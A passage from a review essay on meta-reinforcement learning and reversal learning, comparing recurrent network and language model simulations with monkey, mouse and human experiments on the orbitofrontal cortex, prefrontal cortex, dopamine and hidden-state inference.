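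The 2016 networks had already made a similar adjustment, and the 2018 simulation copied the human experiment more closely. Each test episode had 100 trials in which the options paid 25% and 75% of the time and 100 volatile trials in which the probabilities alternated between 20% and 80% every 25 trials, in either order. Wang and colleagues then estimated, for each run of ten trials, the learning rate at which a simple update rule best reproduced the network's choices. The estimated rate was higher in the volatile periods, as in people.

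About 37% of the network's units tracked whether the current period was volatile. Wang and colleagues also tested whether such units affected the network's behaviour, which they did not do for the value units in the previous task. When they lowered the activity of the two units most strongly tied to volatility by a fixed amount from the start of the volatile period, the network's estimated learning rate fell. This is much better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the network's behaviour depended on these units.

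The outer loop's learning rate in this simulation was 0.00005, and Wang and colleagues stress that the rates they estimated from behaviour were orders of magnitude larger. But the outer rate scales changes to the weights, whereas the behavioural rate is the fraction of a prediction error added to an option's value. The comparison is not needed to show that the outer loop did not produce the adaptation, because the network still adapted during the test, when the outer loop was switched off.

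A less obvious problem is that the training episodes tied volatility to the reliability of rewards. In the stable periods the options paid 25% and 75% of the time, but in the volatile periods one option always paid and the other never did. A network could therefore have learned to react strongly to a loss because rewards in volatile periods were reliable, rather than because they were changing. Wang and colleagues chose this design because it resembled the human task, in which the volatile periods also had slightly more reliable rewards. They report qualitatively similar results from training on the original researchers' model of the task, which does not link volatility to reliability. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because they did not publish those data.

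### Changing the error signal

In the simulated dopamine experiment, unlike the others, Wang and colleagues altered the signal instead of just reading it. In 2014, Stopper and colleagues had interfered with rats' dopamine in three ways. They blocked it when the risky lever gave a reward, blocked it when the safe lever did, or triggered it when the risky lever gave none. The rats chose a lever less often when its rewards came without dopamine, and chose the risky lever more often when its failures came with a burst of dopamine.

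The two-network variant, in which the actor receives the prediction error instead of the reward, reproduced all three shifts. For the two new cases, the simulation subtracted 1 from the prediction error after a choice of the safe option and added 1 after an unrewarded choice of the risky one. Each test episode had ten forced choices, five of each option, followed by 20 free choices.

The simulated rat was easier to mislead than a real one because its actor received information about reward only through the error, and so could not detect when the error was wrong. A real rat can still taste the food when experimenters silence its dopamine cells. Wang and colleagues note elsewhere that a signal such as the taste of juice could carry information about rewards to the prefrontal network. A network that received both this signal and the error might respond much less to a false error, but the simulation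 does not test this.

Other researchers have since built the same kind of model around recorded brain activity. *Choice-selective sequences dominate in cortical relative to thalamic inputs to NAc* describes two models that take as input recorded signals that reach the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum. In one model, dopamine changes synapses from trial to trial, while the other is a recurrent network with fixed weights, where dopamine errors only alter the network's activity. The paper includes the second model because it is unclear whether synapses in this region change quickly enough to support the first. Since both models take the same input, data on choices alone may not be enough to decide between them.

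### How much the 2018 simulations can support

Some of the similarities are impressive, especially the inferred value and the model-based errors, because Wang and colleagues did not design the networks to produce them. They also did not tune the networks to fit the animal data, so they cannot be accused of fitting the model to the answer. But this means that the similarities are only in pattern. A network could get the direction of every effect right and the size badly wrong, and the inferred dopamine response may be an example.

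The comparisons are harder to interpret because one network stands for the whole prefrontal cortex. The recordings of choice and value came from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the volatility signal came from the anterior cingulate, but the same 48 units represent both areas. The finding that 37% of units track volatility cannot explain why the brain would concentrate that signal in one place. The network's results also don't bear specifically on the OFC, although Wang and colleagues note that the OFC may represent hidden states of a task, as the network's two clusters did.

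*A neural network model for the orbitofrontal cortex and task space acquisition* proposes that animals with damage in or near the OFC fail to speed up over repeated reversals because they cannot acquire a representation of the task's structure. The model has a layer that encodes the state of the task, and the paper compares its units with OFC cells recorded during choices between rewards. The model therefore connects reversal with a particular brain region, which the 2018 simulations do not do.

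The gated units might also give the networks an unfair advantage, because they retain information by default. Some researchers think the striatum gates the flow of information into the prefrontal cortex, so the gates may have a counterpart in the brain. Wang and colleagues also argue that meta-RL needs only recurrence, though they did not replace the gated units with simpler ones in these simulations.

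The training method is a more serious problem. In the theory, the dopamine error is a single number sent to many synapses at once. In the simulations, each weight also received its own correction, which backpropagation through time computed over 100 to 300 steps (200 steps, or 50 trials, in the inferred-value task). The simulations thus show what a recurrent network can learn from reward given the right correction for each connection, but not how a real synapse could get that correction from dopamine.

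### A closer comparison with recordings

Kim and colleagues made a much more detailed comparison in 2025. Two monkeys did eight sessions of a reversal task, each with 24 blocks of 80 trials, while electrodes in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex recorded between 573 and 1,023 cells at a time. The researchers also analysed 40 trained networks. These networks could hold a preference over many trials and then drop it without gated units, so gates are not necessary for that.

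The networks' choices matched the monkeys', but this is weak evidence that the networks work like the monkeys' brains, because Kim and colleagues trained them to match. Monkeys switch a few trials late, so the networks were trained to switch about four trials after a statistical model had located the reversal.

The activity is more interesting. For both the monkeys and the networks, Kim and colleagues found the combination of cells or units that best tracked the probability that a reversal had happened. They then followed the strength of that combined signal, x, from one trial k to the next:

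x(k + 1) = x(k) + R(k)

R(k) is the average change in the signal after a reward, or after a missing reward, at point k in the block. A missing reward usually raised the signal and a reward usually lowered it, so the signal added up evidence over several trials. It peaked at the trial on which the subject switched and then fell. This suits a task in which the better option is rewarded only 70% of the time, and it differs from the behavior of a network that resets its rule after one failure.

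The signal rises and falls this way partly because the method looks for activity that goes up and down with the probability of a reversal. Its course within a trial is a more demanding test, because the method does not require it to move in any particular way there. In the monkeys, the signal stayed steady at the start of a trial and changed rapidly when the options appeared. Trials that began with a stronger signal tended to keep a stronger one. Kim and colleagues predicted the signal's course from its state at the start of the trial with an average error of 13% of its size, and these predictions were better than those from shuffled starting states in 86% of trials.

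The networks did much the same, but their signal stayed steady at the start of a trial only when Kim and colleagues required the output to stay at zero until the time to choose, much as the monkeys had to keep their eyes on a central point. Networks without this requirement showed more movement early in the trial. The steady period may therefore come from the demand to wait rather than from reversal. This difference also suggests that small changes in trial design can change the activity a lot. The 2018 network for the inferred-value task could show little of this movement because each of its trials had only four steps.

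Kim and colleagues also tested whether the signal affects the switch by pushing a network's activity up or down along the direction that tracked the probability of a reversal. Pushing it down delayed the switch, and pushing it up on the trials just before a switch brought the switch forward. Pushing it in a random direction had much weaker effects. The signal therefore helps to cause the switch in these networks.

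They could not do the same in the monkeys. But across the natural variation in the recordings, a stronger reversal signal on the trial before a switch went with weaker activity for the current choice. This is consistent with the network result, but a third factor could produce the correlation, and Kim and colleagues say that only an experiment that perturbs the cortex could show whether the reversal signal causes the weaker activity.

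Wang and colleagues trained their networks by reward but compared the results only with published patterns, while Kim and colleagues had detailed recordings but trained their networks to copy target choices. Kim and colleagues think such copying may be unnecessary. They cite networks that learned a change-detection task and came to behave like an ideal statistical observer without being trained to copy one. Those networks represented evidence in a simpler, steadier form than the monkeys' cells did, perhaps because each of their trials had only a few steps.

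## Relearning a value or recognising a familiar situation

A learner that switches soon after a reversal may be relearning a value, revising its estimate of how much reward an option gives. Or it may be recognising a familiar situation, inferring from recent outcomes which of two known arrangements now applies, such as "left is rewarded" or "right is rewarded". This arrangement, which the learner cannot observe directly, is the hidden state of the task.

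Suppose a woman's desk lamp does not come on. She may conclude that the lamp is broken, in which case she learns nothing about the kettle. But if she lives somewhere with regular power cuts, she may conclude that the power is off, and then she knows without trying the kettle that it won't work either. She can make this inference only because she has been through power cuts before.

In a reversal task, a learner that relearns values keeps a separate number for each option, as in the simple update rule. A learner that recognises situations can manage with a single number, p, the probability that option A is currently the good one. If the good option pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, both values follow from p:

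V_A = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)

V_B = 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)

Anything that lowers p lowers the value of A and raises the value of B by the same amount. Both kinds of learner therefore have values to represent, so finding a value signal in a brain or a network does not show which kind of learner it is.

### The inference in numbers

Suppose there is a 5% chance after each trial that the options swap, and the learner is 95% sure that A is the good one. It chooses A and gets nothing. This happens 20% of the time if A is good and 80% of the time if B is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the new probability that A is good:

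(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.19 / 0.23 = 0.826

The options may also have swapped since that trial, so the probability for the next one is slightly lower:

0.826 × 0.95 + 0.174 × 0.05 = 0.793

The learner is still 79% sure that A is the good option, so it chooses A again. If A is rewarded, the learner's confidence returns to about 90%. If A goes unrewarded a second time, the same calculation lowers its confidence to 49%. B is now slightly more likely to be the good option, so the learner switches.

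The table compares this learner with one that uses the simple update rule, with a learning rate of 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0.

| | Inference: probability that A is good | Inference: value of A | Inference: value of B | Update rule: value of A | Update rule: value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first miss | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After one miss | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.20 |
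| After two misses | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.20 |

With the update rule, the value of A does not fall below that of B until the fourteenth miss in a row. With a learning rate of 0.5, two misses would make the values equal, so a fast value learner can switch about as soon as one that infers the state. The clearest difference is that inferring the state more than doubles the value of B before the learner has tried B again.

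The number of misses needed before switching depends on the task. In the earlier example, where a reversal was only half as likely, the evidence did not favour a switch until the third miss. If the good option is always rewarded and the bad one never is, one miss on A brings the probability that A was good on that trial to zero, so this inference produces one-trial reversal.

Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, tested whether monkeys reason in this way. Four macaques chose between rectangles on the left and right of a screen, each of which gave juice with some probability. In some sessions the two probabilities were linked, so that when one was high the other was usually low. In others they changed independently. After one unrewarded choice, the monkeys switched at about the same rate in both kinds of session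 (47% and 43%). After two in a row, they switched 73% of the time in linked sessions and 53% in independent ones.

A monkey that tracked only values might also have persisted longer in the independent sessions, because both sides were sometimes poor at once. Marche and colleagues got better evidence by fitting two Bayesian models to the choices. One estimated each side's reward probability and how uncertain that estimate was. The other also estimated the probability of a reversal. It fitted most linked sessions better, while the simpler model fitted most independent sessions better. Macaques therefore seem able to use either method, depending on the task.

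Inference does not explain everything the monkeys did. After three missing rewards in a row, the switching rates fell to 39% and 24%, but a learner that adds up evidence should become more likely to switch with each miss. Marche and colleagues point out that animals sometimes disengage for a while, and a monkey that is still choosing the same side after two misses may have stopped paying attention.

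### Why training by reward leads to this calculation

Training a recurrent network by reward does not instruct it to apply Bayes' rule. It only makes the network more likely to repeat choices that bring more reward on average, but this is enough to produce choices consistent with the rule. Suppose that 1,000 training episodes have looked the same to the network so far, and that A is the good option in 950 of them. The network chooses A in all 1,000. It gets no reward in 190 of the 950 episodes where A is good, and none in 40 of the 50 where B is good.

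That makes 230 episodes with a miss. The network's inputs have been identical in all of them, so it must respond to them in the same way. A is good in 190 of the 230, or 83%, the figure that Bayes' rule gave. The weights that earn the most reward therefore make the network act as if A had an 83% chance of being good. The same reasoning applies after any other sequence of outcomes.

Pedro Ortega and others made the general argument in 2019. A learner is Bayes-optimal if it gets the highest average reward possible without knowing in advance which task it faces. Training on randomly drawn tasks pushes a network towards that maximum, so a fully trained network should behave like a Bayes-optimal learner.

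Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. Ten were prediction tasks, such as predicting the next toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. The trained networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from those of the optimal learner.

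Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the recurrent network and the optimal learner. To predict coin tosses optimally, a learner needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. They trained a separate network to translate the recurrent network's activity into the optimal learner's memory, and the translated memory led to nearly the same outputs. Translation in the other direction was less accurate. They think the recurrent network keeps information that the optimal learner discards, such as the order of the tosses.

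In the bandit tasks, the activity of untrained networks also translated fairly well, probably because a large random network retains most of its input. The match in outputs is therefore stronger evidence than the match in activity. More importantly, the payoffs never changed within an episode, so the experiments did not include reversals. Ortega's argument also covers reversal tasks, but only for networks that can represent the optimal procedure and have fully learned it. Training by reward can fail to achieve this, as it did for Duan and colleagues' networks, which did worse than Gittins indices in long games.

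Being Bayes-optimal does not always mean recognising a situation, either. Suppose two arms have independent payoff probabilities that could be anything from 0 to 1. After n tries on an arm, the best estimate of its payoff is (wins + 1)/(n + 2), and the next outcome r changes that estimate Q as follows:

Q ← Q + (r − Q)/(n + 3)

This is the model-free update rule with a learning rate that shrinks with experience, from 1/3 on the first try to 1/4 on the second. The same kind of training should therefore produce something like a value learner if the arms are independent, and a learner that recognises situations if the tasks alternate between two arrangements. The network that revalued an unseen target in the dopamine simulation had trained on only two arrangements, and its activity fell into two clusters, as this account predicts.

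### The cost of fitting one family of tasks

If only her lamp is broken, the woman who is used to power cuts will go without tea for no reason. A learner tuned to the 80/20 task makes a similar mistake if A's chance of reward drops to 20% while B's stays at 20%. Two misses on A raise its estimate for B from 0.23 to 0.51, although B is no better than before. The learner will keep switching between the two options, because it cannot recognise a situation in which both are bad. A value learner would eventually find out that both are rewarded 20% of the time.

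Wang and colleagues saw a drawback of this kind when they moved networks from linked arms to independent ones. The range of the training tasks matters too. Networks trained on linked arms with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, or 0.25 and 0.75, did about as well on 0.4/0.6 arms as networks trained on those harder arms. But networks trained only on the harder arms did relatively poorly on all the other linked bandits. This is possibly because a miss on 0.4/0.6 arms is only 1.5 times as likely on the worse arm as on the better one, compared with nine times on 0.1/0.9 arms, so networks trained only on such weak evidence may react too little to strong evidence.

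A Bayes-optimal learner also cannot detect that a task is unfamiliar. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), such learners act in new situations as if the uncertainty were known, while people tend to avoid options whose odds are unknown. The paper proposes changes to training that make networks sensitive to unknown odds.

More training on the new tasks could correct the mismatch, but Wang and colleagues froze their networks' weights during testing. An animal's synapses keep changing throughout its life.

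Some artificial networks also change their weights while in use. Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, built one that adjusts its own connections at every step. It keeps information from one step to the next entirely in those connections, so freezing them would stop it from adapting. Its fast learning still depends on slow training, which tunes the rule for adjusting the connections. The rule is fixed once training ends and may suit some tasks better than others. Chalvidal and colleagues consider generality, which includes transfer to tasks unlike those in training, the hardest goal for current meta-RL methods.

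### Language models on reversal tasks

Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can also adapt with fixed weights. A standard transformer works from the whole history of the task, supplied as text, each time it produces an output, whereas a recurrent network keeps track of that history through activity it passes around a loop. Researchers say that the transformer adapts in context.

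*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used a task that separates recognition from relearning. On each trial, the subject saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answered left or right. A correct answer earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct answers to all four words reversed at once. A subject who relearns each word separately will get each one wrong the first time it appears after a reversal, while a subject who recognises that the other set of answers now applies will get only the first word shown after it wrong.

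Zeng and Wang gave the task to people online and kept the data from the 41 who got at least 80% right. They also ran 11 openly available language models, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, for 30 sessions each. A session counted as showing inference if, across all its switches, the subject answered the second new word correctly more often than expected by chance. Only 16.2% of these models' sessions passed, a much lower share than for people, although larger models passed more often. Commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did better, but they were tested in only 27 sessions altogether.

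Pure guessing would pass at most 5% of the time, so a 16.2% pass rate is probably not just luck. But the open models' average accuracy on that word was 45%, slightly worse than guessing. In the sessions that passed, accuracy jumped from near zero on the first trial after a switch to about 80% for the models and over 90% for people. Much of this jump comes from including only sessions that passed. In a session with 12 switches, for example, a subject has to get at least 10 right to pass, which is 83%.

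Zeng and Wang then trained the models further on other sessions of the same task, with different words and trial orders. The share of sessions that passed rose to 76.1%, and accuracy on the next new word rose to 77%. This fits the idea that practice on a family of tasks teaches a learner to recognise the situations in it. But the models learned by predicting the text of a session rather than by earning reward. The test also came from the same family, so the result does not show whether the skill transfers beyond it.

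The study also gave feedback differently from an animal experiment. According to the methods section, the models received a record of the correct answer and its payoff for every past trial, including those they had answered wrongly. With two possible answers and reliable rewards, this carries the same information as a missing reward. But the models did not have to learn from the absence of an expected reward, which is the event Rolls's account depends on.

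Zeng and Wang also trained a simple classifier to tell the two arrangements apart from the models' activity on two of the words, then tested it on the other two. It was right 85% of the time in sessions that passed and 75% in the others, so the passing sessions had a clearer signal of the arrangement that was shared across words. In a separate experiment, they trained the models to make the internal difference between the two arrangements more consistent, without training them to predict the text. The share of sessions that passed rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. This is better evidence that such a signal helps than the correlation is, although the training relies on knowing which arrangement applied on each trial.

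Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested reversal with unreliable rewards. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these odds swapped once, after 50 trials. They mainly tested Centaur, a language model that other researchers had made by further training Llama 3.1 on human choices from 160 experiments, including a reversal task. Across 32 runs, Centaur's shift to the newly better option was weak and varied a lot. In some runs it stuck with the old option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. The larger Llama model without the extra training came closer to the expected pattern, which Namazova and colleagues took from a simulated value learner with a learning rate of 0.5.

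Centaur was nevertheless better than Llama at predicting the simulated learner's next choice. Namazova and colleagues explain that a subject that adapts well still repeats its last choice on most trials, so a model that predicts repetition will be right nearly every time except at the switch. When such a model makes its own choices, it tends to keep repeating the same one. Centaur's extra training had included reversals, so practice with reversals is not enough if a model can do well in training without learning to switch.

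Centaur also did worse than people on a card-sorting test in which the rule for matching cards changes without warning, and it kept using the old rule much more often. Other models have done better on that test, including a Gemini model that was accurate and consistent in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025). Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may not fail in the same way.

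Other studies of language models used bandit tasks whose payoffs did not reverse, so they are only indirect evidence. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two equally good options for 100 trials. People split their choices about evenly, but the models almost always chose the option labelled X first and tended to stay with it after an early win. When one option was better, the models at their least random settings chose it 95% to 98% of the time and rarely checked the other. A model that relearned values would need to check the other option to discover that it had improved, whereas a model that recognised a reversal from its own misses would not.

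Training by reward can make this worse. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), language models trained by reward to imitate UCB often outperformed it, using versions of the method that could abandon an option too early after a few poor results. That may work well when the options' rewards are fixed, but it would work badly if the abandoned option later became the good one.

In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) trained a transformer on a range of planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments, and it learned to adapt to new environments in context. It stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and retrieved them when it had to choose, a strategy that matched neither standard model-free learning nor model-based planning.

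## Tests of the theory in animal brains

Wang and colleagues propose that synapses in an animal's prefrontal cortex change slowly while it practises a kind of task, and that fast learning then happens through activity in the same region. If they are right, keeping those synapses from strengthening should hold back a beginner but not an expert, while silencing the cells should disrupt an expert immediately. Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) carried out both experiments in the OFC of mice in *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, and trained recurrent networks on the same task for comparison.

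### The mice and their paired networks

A mouse with its head held in place waited for a tone and then licked a spout on its left or right for water. On every trial, a program loaded each spout with a probability of either 0.6 for one and 0.1 for the other, or 0.525 and 0.175. The better spout changed without a cue every 60 to 80 trials. A loaded spout stayed loaded until the mouse licked it, so a neglected spout became more likely to give water, as in Tsutsui's task with monkeys.

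Each of the five networks completed 300 sessions of 500 trials. Their weights changed only at the end of a session, so within a session they could follow the reversals only through their activity. Their units had no gates, unlike those in the 2018 simulations, and each network received its last choice and outcome for just one time step, so only the recurrent connections between units could keep that information until the next choice.

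Both the mice and the networks learned to prefer the side that had recently given rewards more often. The networks also learned to return to a neglected spout, but the mice did not, even though for about two weeks beforehand the experimenters had rewarded them only for switching sides on every trial. Because the mice and the networks solved the task somewhat differently, the comparison is mainly useful for finding out where each stores what it has learned.

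### Stopping synapses from strengthening

Cells need an enzyme called CaMKII to strengthen their synapses. Hattori and colleagues used a virus to give OFC cells a protein that inhibits CaMKII under blue light. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves existing connections unchanged. In slices of OFC, it stopped the growth that normally accompanies strengthening, and in the motor cortex of living mice it suppressed the same kind of growth over days of learning.

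Five mice had the inhibitor, and five littermates had a harmless fluorescent protein instead. Both groups received blue light in the OFC for three seconds after every choice in 30 daily sessions, and the person who trained them did not know which mice had the inhibitor. The groups did equally well for the first five sessions. After that, the mice with the inhibitor kept learning, but more slowly. From the sixth to the twentieth session, they chose the better spout less often than the other mice and relied less on recent rewards, and they were still behind in the last ten sessions.

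A network cannot improve if its weights never change, so the mice should not have improved if this slow learning happened only in the OFC and the inhibitor blocked all of it. Either synapses elsewhere contributed or some OFC synapses could still strengthen, and the experiment does not show which.

One control measurement is awkward for the theory. After 30 sessions with the light, Hattori and colleagues recorded OFC cells in one mouse with the inhibitor and one without, and the cells encoded value about equally well in both. They took this as a sign that the treatment had not damaged the cells. But if strengthening synapses builds the value signals, those signals might be expected to be weaker in a mouse that had gone 30 sessions without that strengthening. The mouse with the inhibitor may have caught up by then, and comparing two mice can't settle the question.

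Hattori and colleagues tested experts using five other mice. They trained these mice without activating the inhibitor until their use of past rewards and choices had been stable for a week, then activated it on alternate days for twenty days. They detected no difference in performance or in the use of past rewards between days with and without inhibition. This agrees with the results from the networks, which adapted within each session while their weights stayed fixed.

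With five mice, the experiment could have missed a small effect, although comparing each mouse with itself makes this less likely. Hattori and colleagues also point out that some changes in synapses do not need CaMKII, such as short-lived changes in how much chemical messenger a synapse releases. The inhibitor acted only in the OFC, so synapses in the striatum could still have changed after every trial, as the standard dopamine account holds. The result therefore makes it unlikely that expert mice store each new outcome by CaMKII-dependent strengthening in the OFC, but it does not show that their brains adapt with fixed synaptic weights.

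### Silencing the cells

Hattori and colleagues silenced the OFC by using red light to activate its inhibitory cells on about 13% of trials, from shortly after one choice until the next. In six expert mice, the silencing largely abolished the influence of past rewards on the next choice. The same light had no significant effect in five mice without the light-sensitive channel.

The mice fell back on a preference for one side rather than choosing at random, and this preference drifted over several days. Silencing the OFC in only one hemisphere had a similar effect, and the preferred side did not depend on which hemisphere the experimenters silenced. In the networks, switching off 30% of the units just before a choice also weakened the influence of past outcomes and strengthened a fixed preference for one side.

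The results from later trials are harder to fit to the theory, because the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one. If activity in the OFC were the only record of those rewards, several seconds of silencing should have erased it. The light may have left enough cells active to keep the record. More likely, other regions also held it, and Hattori and colleagues think the OFC works with regions that maintain values. That would fit the theory, whose recurrent network stands for several connected regions, but it would mean the OFC is only part of the fast learner.

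Hattori and colleagues also followed 14 groups of OFC cells in seven mice throughout training, using a fluorescent protein that brightens when a cell is active. They looked for three signals: the difference between the values of left and right, the sum of the two values, and the value of the side the mouse had just chosen. Expert mice had all three. In the networks, all three grew stronger with training, and networks with stronger signals relied more on past rewards.

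In the mice, this was true of the sum and the chosen value, but not of the difference. The difference signal did not grow detectably, and its strength did not correlate with how much a mouse relied on past rewards. A subject needs the difference to decide which side to choose, but Hattori and colleagues suggest that the strength of the difference signal in the OFC does not limit how well mice use rewards. It is also possible that another region makes the comparison.

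This is the most direct evidence so far that a brain divides fast and slow learning as the theory proposes, but we can learn little from it about the reversal Rolls has in mind. The rewards were unreliable, the mice chose between two sides rather than two stimuli, and Rolls doubts that rodents can reverse in one trial. The analysis also did not test whether a failure on the left raised the value of the right. Expert mice may have been recognising a familiar arrangement or updating two values quickly, and either would be consistent with the theory.

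### Do macaques need the orbitofrontal cortex to reverse?

In the early experiments that Deng and colleagues describe, macaques with a damaged OFC reversed slowly. Surgeons had usually removed the tissue by suction, which also cuts nerve fibres that pass beneath it to other regions. In 2013, Rudebeck and colleagues instead injected a toxin that kills cells but spares these fibres, and their macaques reversed normally. They also found that removing just a thin strip at the back of the OFC by suction slowed reversal. Cut fibres, rather than the loss of OFC cells, therefore probably slowed the animals in the earlier experiments.

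There are two candidates for the fibres, and a suction lesion could damage both. Eldridge, Mohanty and colleagues (2024), in *Aspiration removal of orbitofrontal cortex disrupts cholinergic fibers of passage*, report that suction damages fibres that supply the anterior cingulate cortex with the chemical messenger acetylcholine. Marche and colleagues suggest that it disrupts communication between the hippocampus, a temporal-lobe structure best known for its role in memory, and the dorsomedial frontal cortex, on the upper inner surface of the frontal lobe. Some of the fibres linking these regions run beneath the OFC.

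Sallet, Noonan and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral flexibility is associated with changes in structure and function*, looked for the regions that reversal does depend on. They scanned the brains of nine macaques before and after months of training on reversals with fully reliable rewards. Four chose between objects and five between places. By the end of training, the rewarded option changed after every 25 correct choices, five times a day. Ten other macaques learned to tell stimuli apart without reversals, and another ten had no formal training.

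Compared with the other animals, the macaques that had learned to reverse gained grey matter in four parts of the frontal lobes: the lateral OFC, the back of the OFC where it meets the insula, the lateral prefrontal cortex and the cingulate cortex. The result held when Sallet and colleagues left out the untrained animals. In scans of activity at rest, the back of the OFC became more closely coupled with the other three regions. In a separate comparison, two macaques with suction lesions of the OFC showed changes in the same network.

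The scans cannot show whether any of these regions is necessary for reversal, or what changed in the tissue. The statistical test was also fairly lenient. Sallet and colleagues accepted a change if it appeared in the same place in both hemispheres with a combined probability of 0.001, or about 0.03 for each hemisphere. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if chance differences in the hemispheres are independent, but a difference in general health, for example, could affect both sides in the same way. The main support for their conclusion is that separate comparisons identified the same regions.

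Two of the four regions are parts of the OFC. The fibre-sparing lesions that left reversal intact were in the central OFC, between the two main grooves on the underside of the frontal lobe. They do not directly contradict Rolls's human imaging study, which found a reversal response in the lateral OFC. According to Marche and colleagues, damage to this lateral area, which some anatomists assign to the neighbouring prefrontal cortex, makes it hard for macaques to work out which choice caused which reward. But this difficulty appears mostly with many options and unreliable rewards, rather than in a simple two-way reversal.

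Marche and colleagues also scanned the four macaques described earlier during the task, looking for brain activity that tracked how likely a reversal was. The animals adjusted their strategy to whether the two sides' rewards were linked. When the rewards were linked, activity in the dorsomedial frontal cortex and the hippocampus rose with the estimated probability of a reversal. The frontal signal was strongest around the time of the choice, while the hippocampal signal mainly reflected how much each outcome had changed the estimate. Part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, tracked the difference in value between the two sides.

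They then used ultrasound to disrupt these regions in three other macaques. A 40-second burst before the task changes behaviour for about an hour. On different days, they aimed it at the dorsomedial frontal cortex, the hippocampus or the thalamus, or did the same preparations without the ultrasound. Disrupting any of the three regions made the animals' switching depend less on the probability of a reversal and reduced the number of rewards they won.

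The type of error depended on which region received ultrasound. After ultrasound to the dorsomedial frontal cortex, whether the macaques switched sides depended only on the recent success of the side they had been choosing, as in a learner that updates a single value and ignores the rest of the task. After ultrasound to the thalamus, a high probability of a reversal made them less likely to switch.

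The ultrasound results come from only three animals, but they are better evidence than the scans that these regions help macaques infer a reversal. Marche and colleagues did not aim ultrasound at the OFC, so their results do not show what disrupting it would do. The animals also chose between places, and Marche and colleagues accept that the OFC may matter less for choices between actions than for choices between stimuli, though researchers disagree about this. The claims of Rolls and colleagues concern only stimuli.

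The frontal activity extended towards the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, where Kim and colleagues found a signal that built up before monkeys switched. In macaques, the evidence for a fast learner that infers reversals is therefore stronger for the upper part of the prefrontal cortex than for the OFC.

Experiments on rodents have found the opposite. In *Measuring discrimination- and reversal learning in mouse models within 4 days*, mice whose OFC had been damaged with a toxin learned the original choice as quickly as other mice but needed significantly more attempts to reverse it. *Dopaminergic control of cognitive flexibility in humans and animals*, a review, notes that many experiments with rodents and New World monkeys, such as marmosets, have also found impairments after lesions that spare fibres, though these are often temporary.

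Part of the disagreement may be over which region is called the OFC. Sallet and colleagues suggest that the region given that name in rodents and New World monkeys may be more like the back of the macaque OFC and the adjoining insula, where they found increased grey matter. If so, the mouse and macaque results are closer than they seem, and Hattori and colleagues' mouse result should not be applied to the central OFC of primates.

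Rolls's case for the OFC rests mainly on the macaque recordings, which *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* also cites. These recordings do not refute the lesion result, because OFC cells could reflect a reversal computed in other regions.

Rolls could answer that the lesion experiments did not measure one-trial reversal. The macaques that Sallet and colleagues trained were about 80% correct by the end, or about six errors for every 25 correct choices, even though the rewards were completely reliable. An animal that switched after one missing reward would have made only one error. If the animals with lesions also took several trials to reverse, the experiments tested a slower process than the one Rolls describes, and losing the OFC might still prevent fast reversal.

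Rolls could also cite *Contributions of Lateral and Orbital Frontal Regions to Abstract Rule Acquisition*, in which monkeys with orbital frontal lesions had difficulty both learning and reversing an abstract rule. But the paper acknowledges that the lesions may have disrupted communication with other regions, including the anterior cingulate cortex. The same problem weakened the older evidence.

The recordings still fit Rolls's theory if the OFC represents what things are worth but is not the region that detects reversals. Marche and colleagues cite experiments, including the 2013 one, in which OFC lesions changed how animals make decisions about value. The flexibility condition does not require fast reversal, so the lesion dispute weakens Rolls's explanation of one-trial reversal more than it weakens his definition of emotion.

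### Dopamine and hidden states

In Bromberg-Martin's monkeys, dopamine cells responded to a target's inferred value before the animals had sampled it again. Experiments on mice have produced similar results. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, mice chose between two options, and their dopamine release depended on earlier outcomes of both the option they had just chosen and the other one. In *Belief state representation in the dopamine system*, mice were trained extensively on two hidden states, each with its own reward size, and then received rewards of intermediate sizes. Their dopamine responses were consistent with prediction errors calculated from the animals' belief about which state they were in.

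Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, went further by changing the signal. Mice did a version of the two-step task in which they first chose left or right, and the two states were an upper and a lower port. In some blocks the upper port gave a reward 80% of the time and the lower port 20%, in others the reverse, and in others each port gave a reward 50% of the time.

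A mouse that had just received a reward at the upper port had a smaller dopamine response when the lower port lit up on the next trial. The reward had therefore lowered the value of a port the mouse had not visited. A standard model-based learner would update only the port it had visited, so this result favours inference about a single hidden state. Models of both kinds fitted the mice's choices about equally well, so the choices alone could not distinguish between them.

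Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then used light to stimulate dopamine cells on a quarter of trials in seven mice, with five others as controls. Stimulation just after the first choice made the mouse more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not change the next choice, and neither did inhibiting dopamine cells at the outcome in a further seven mice.

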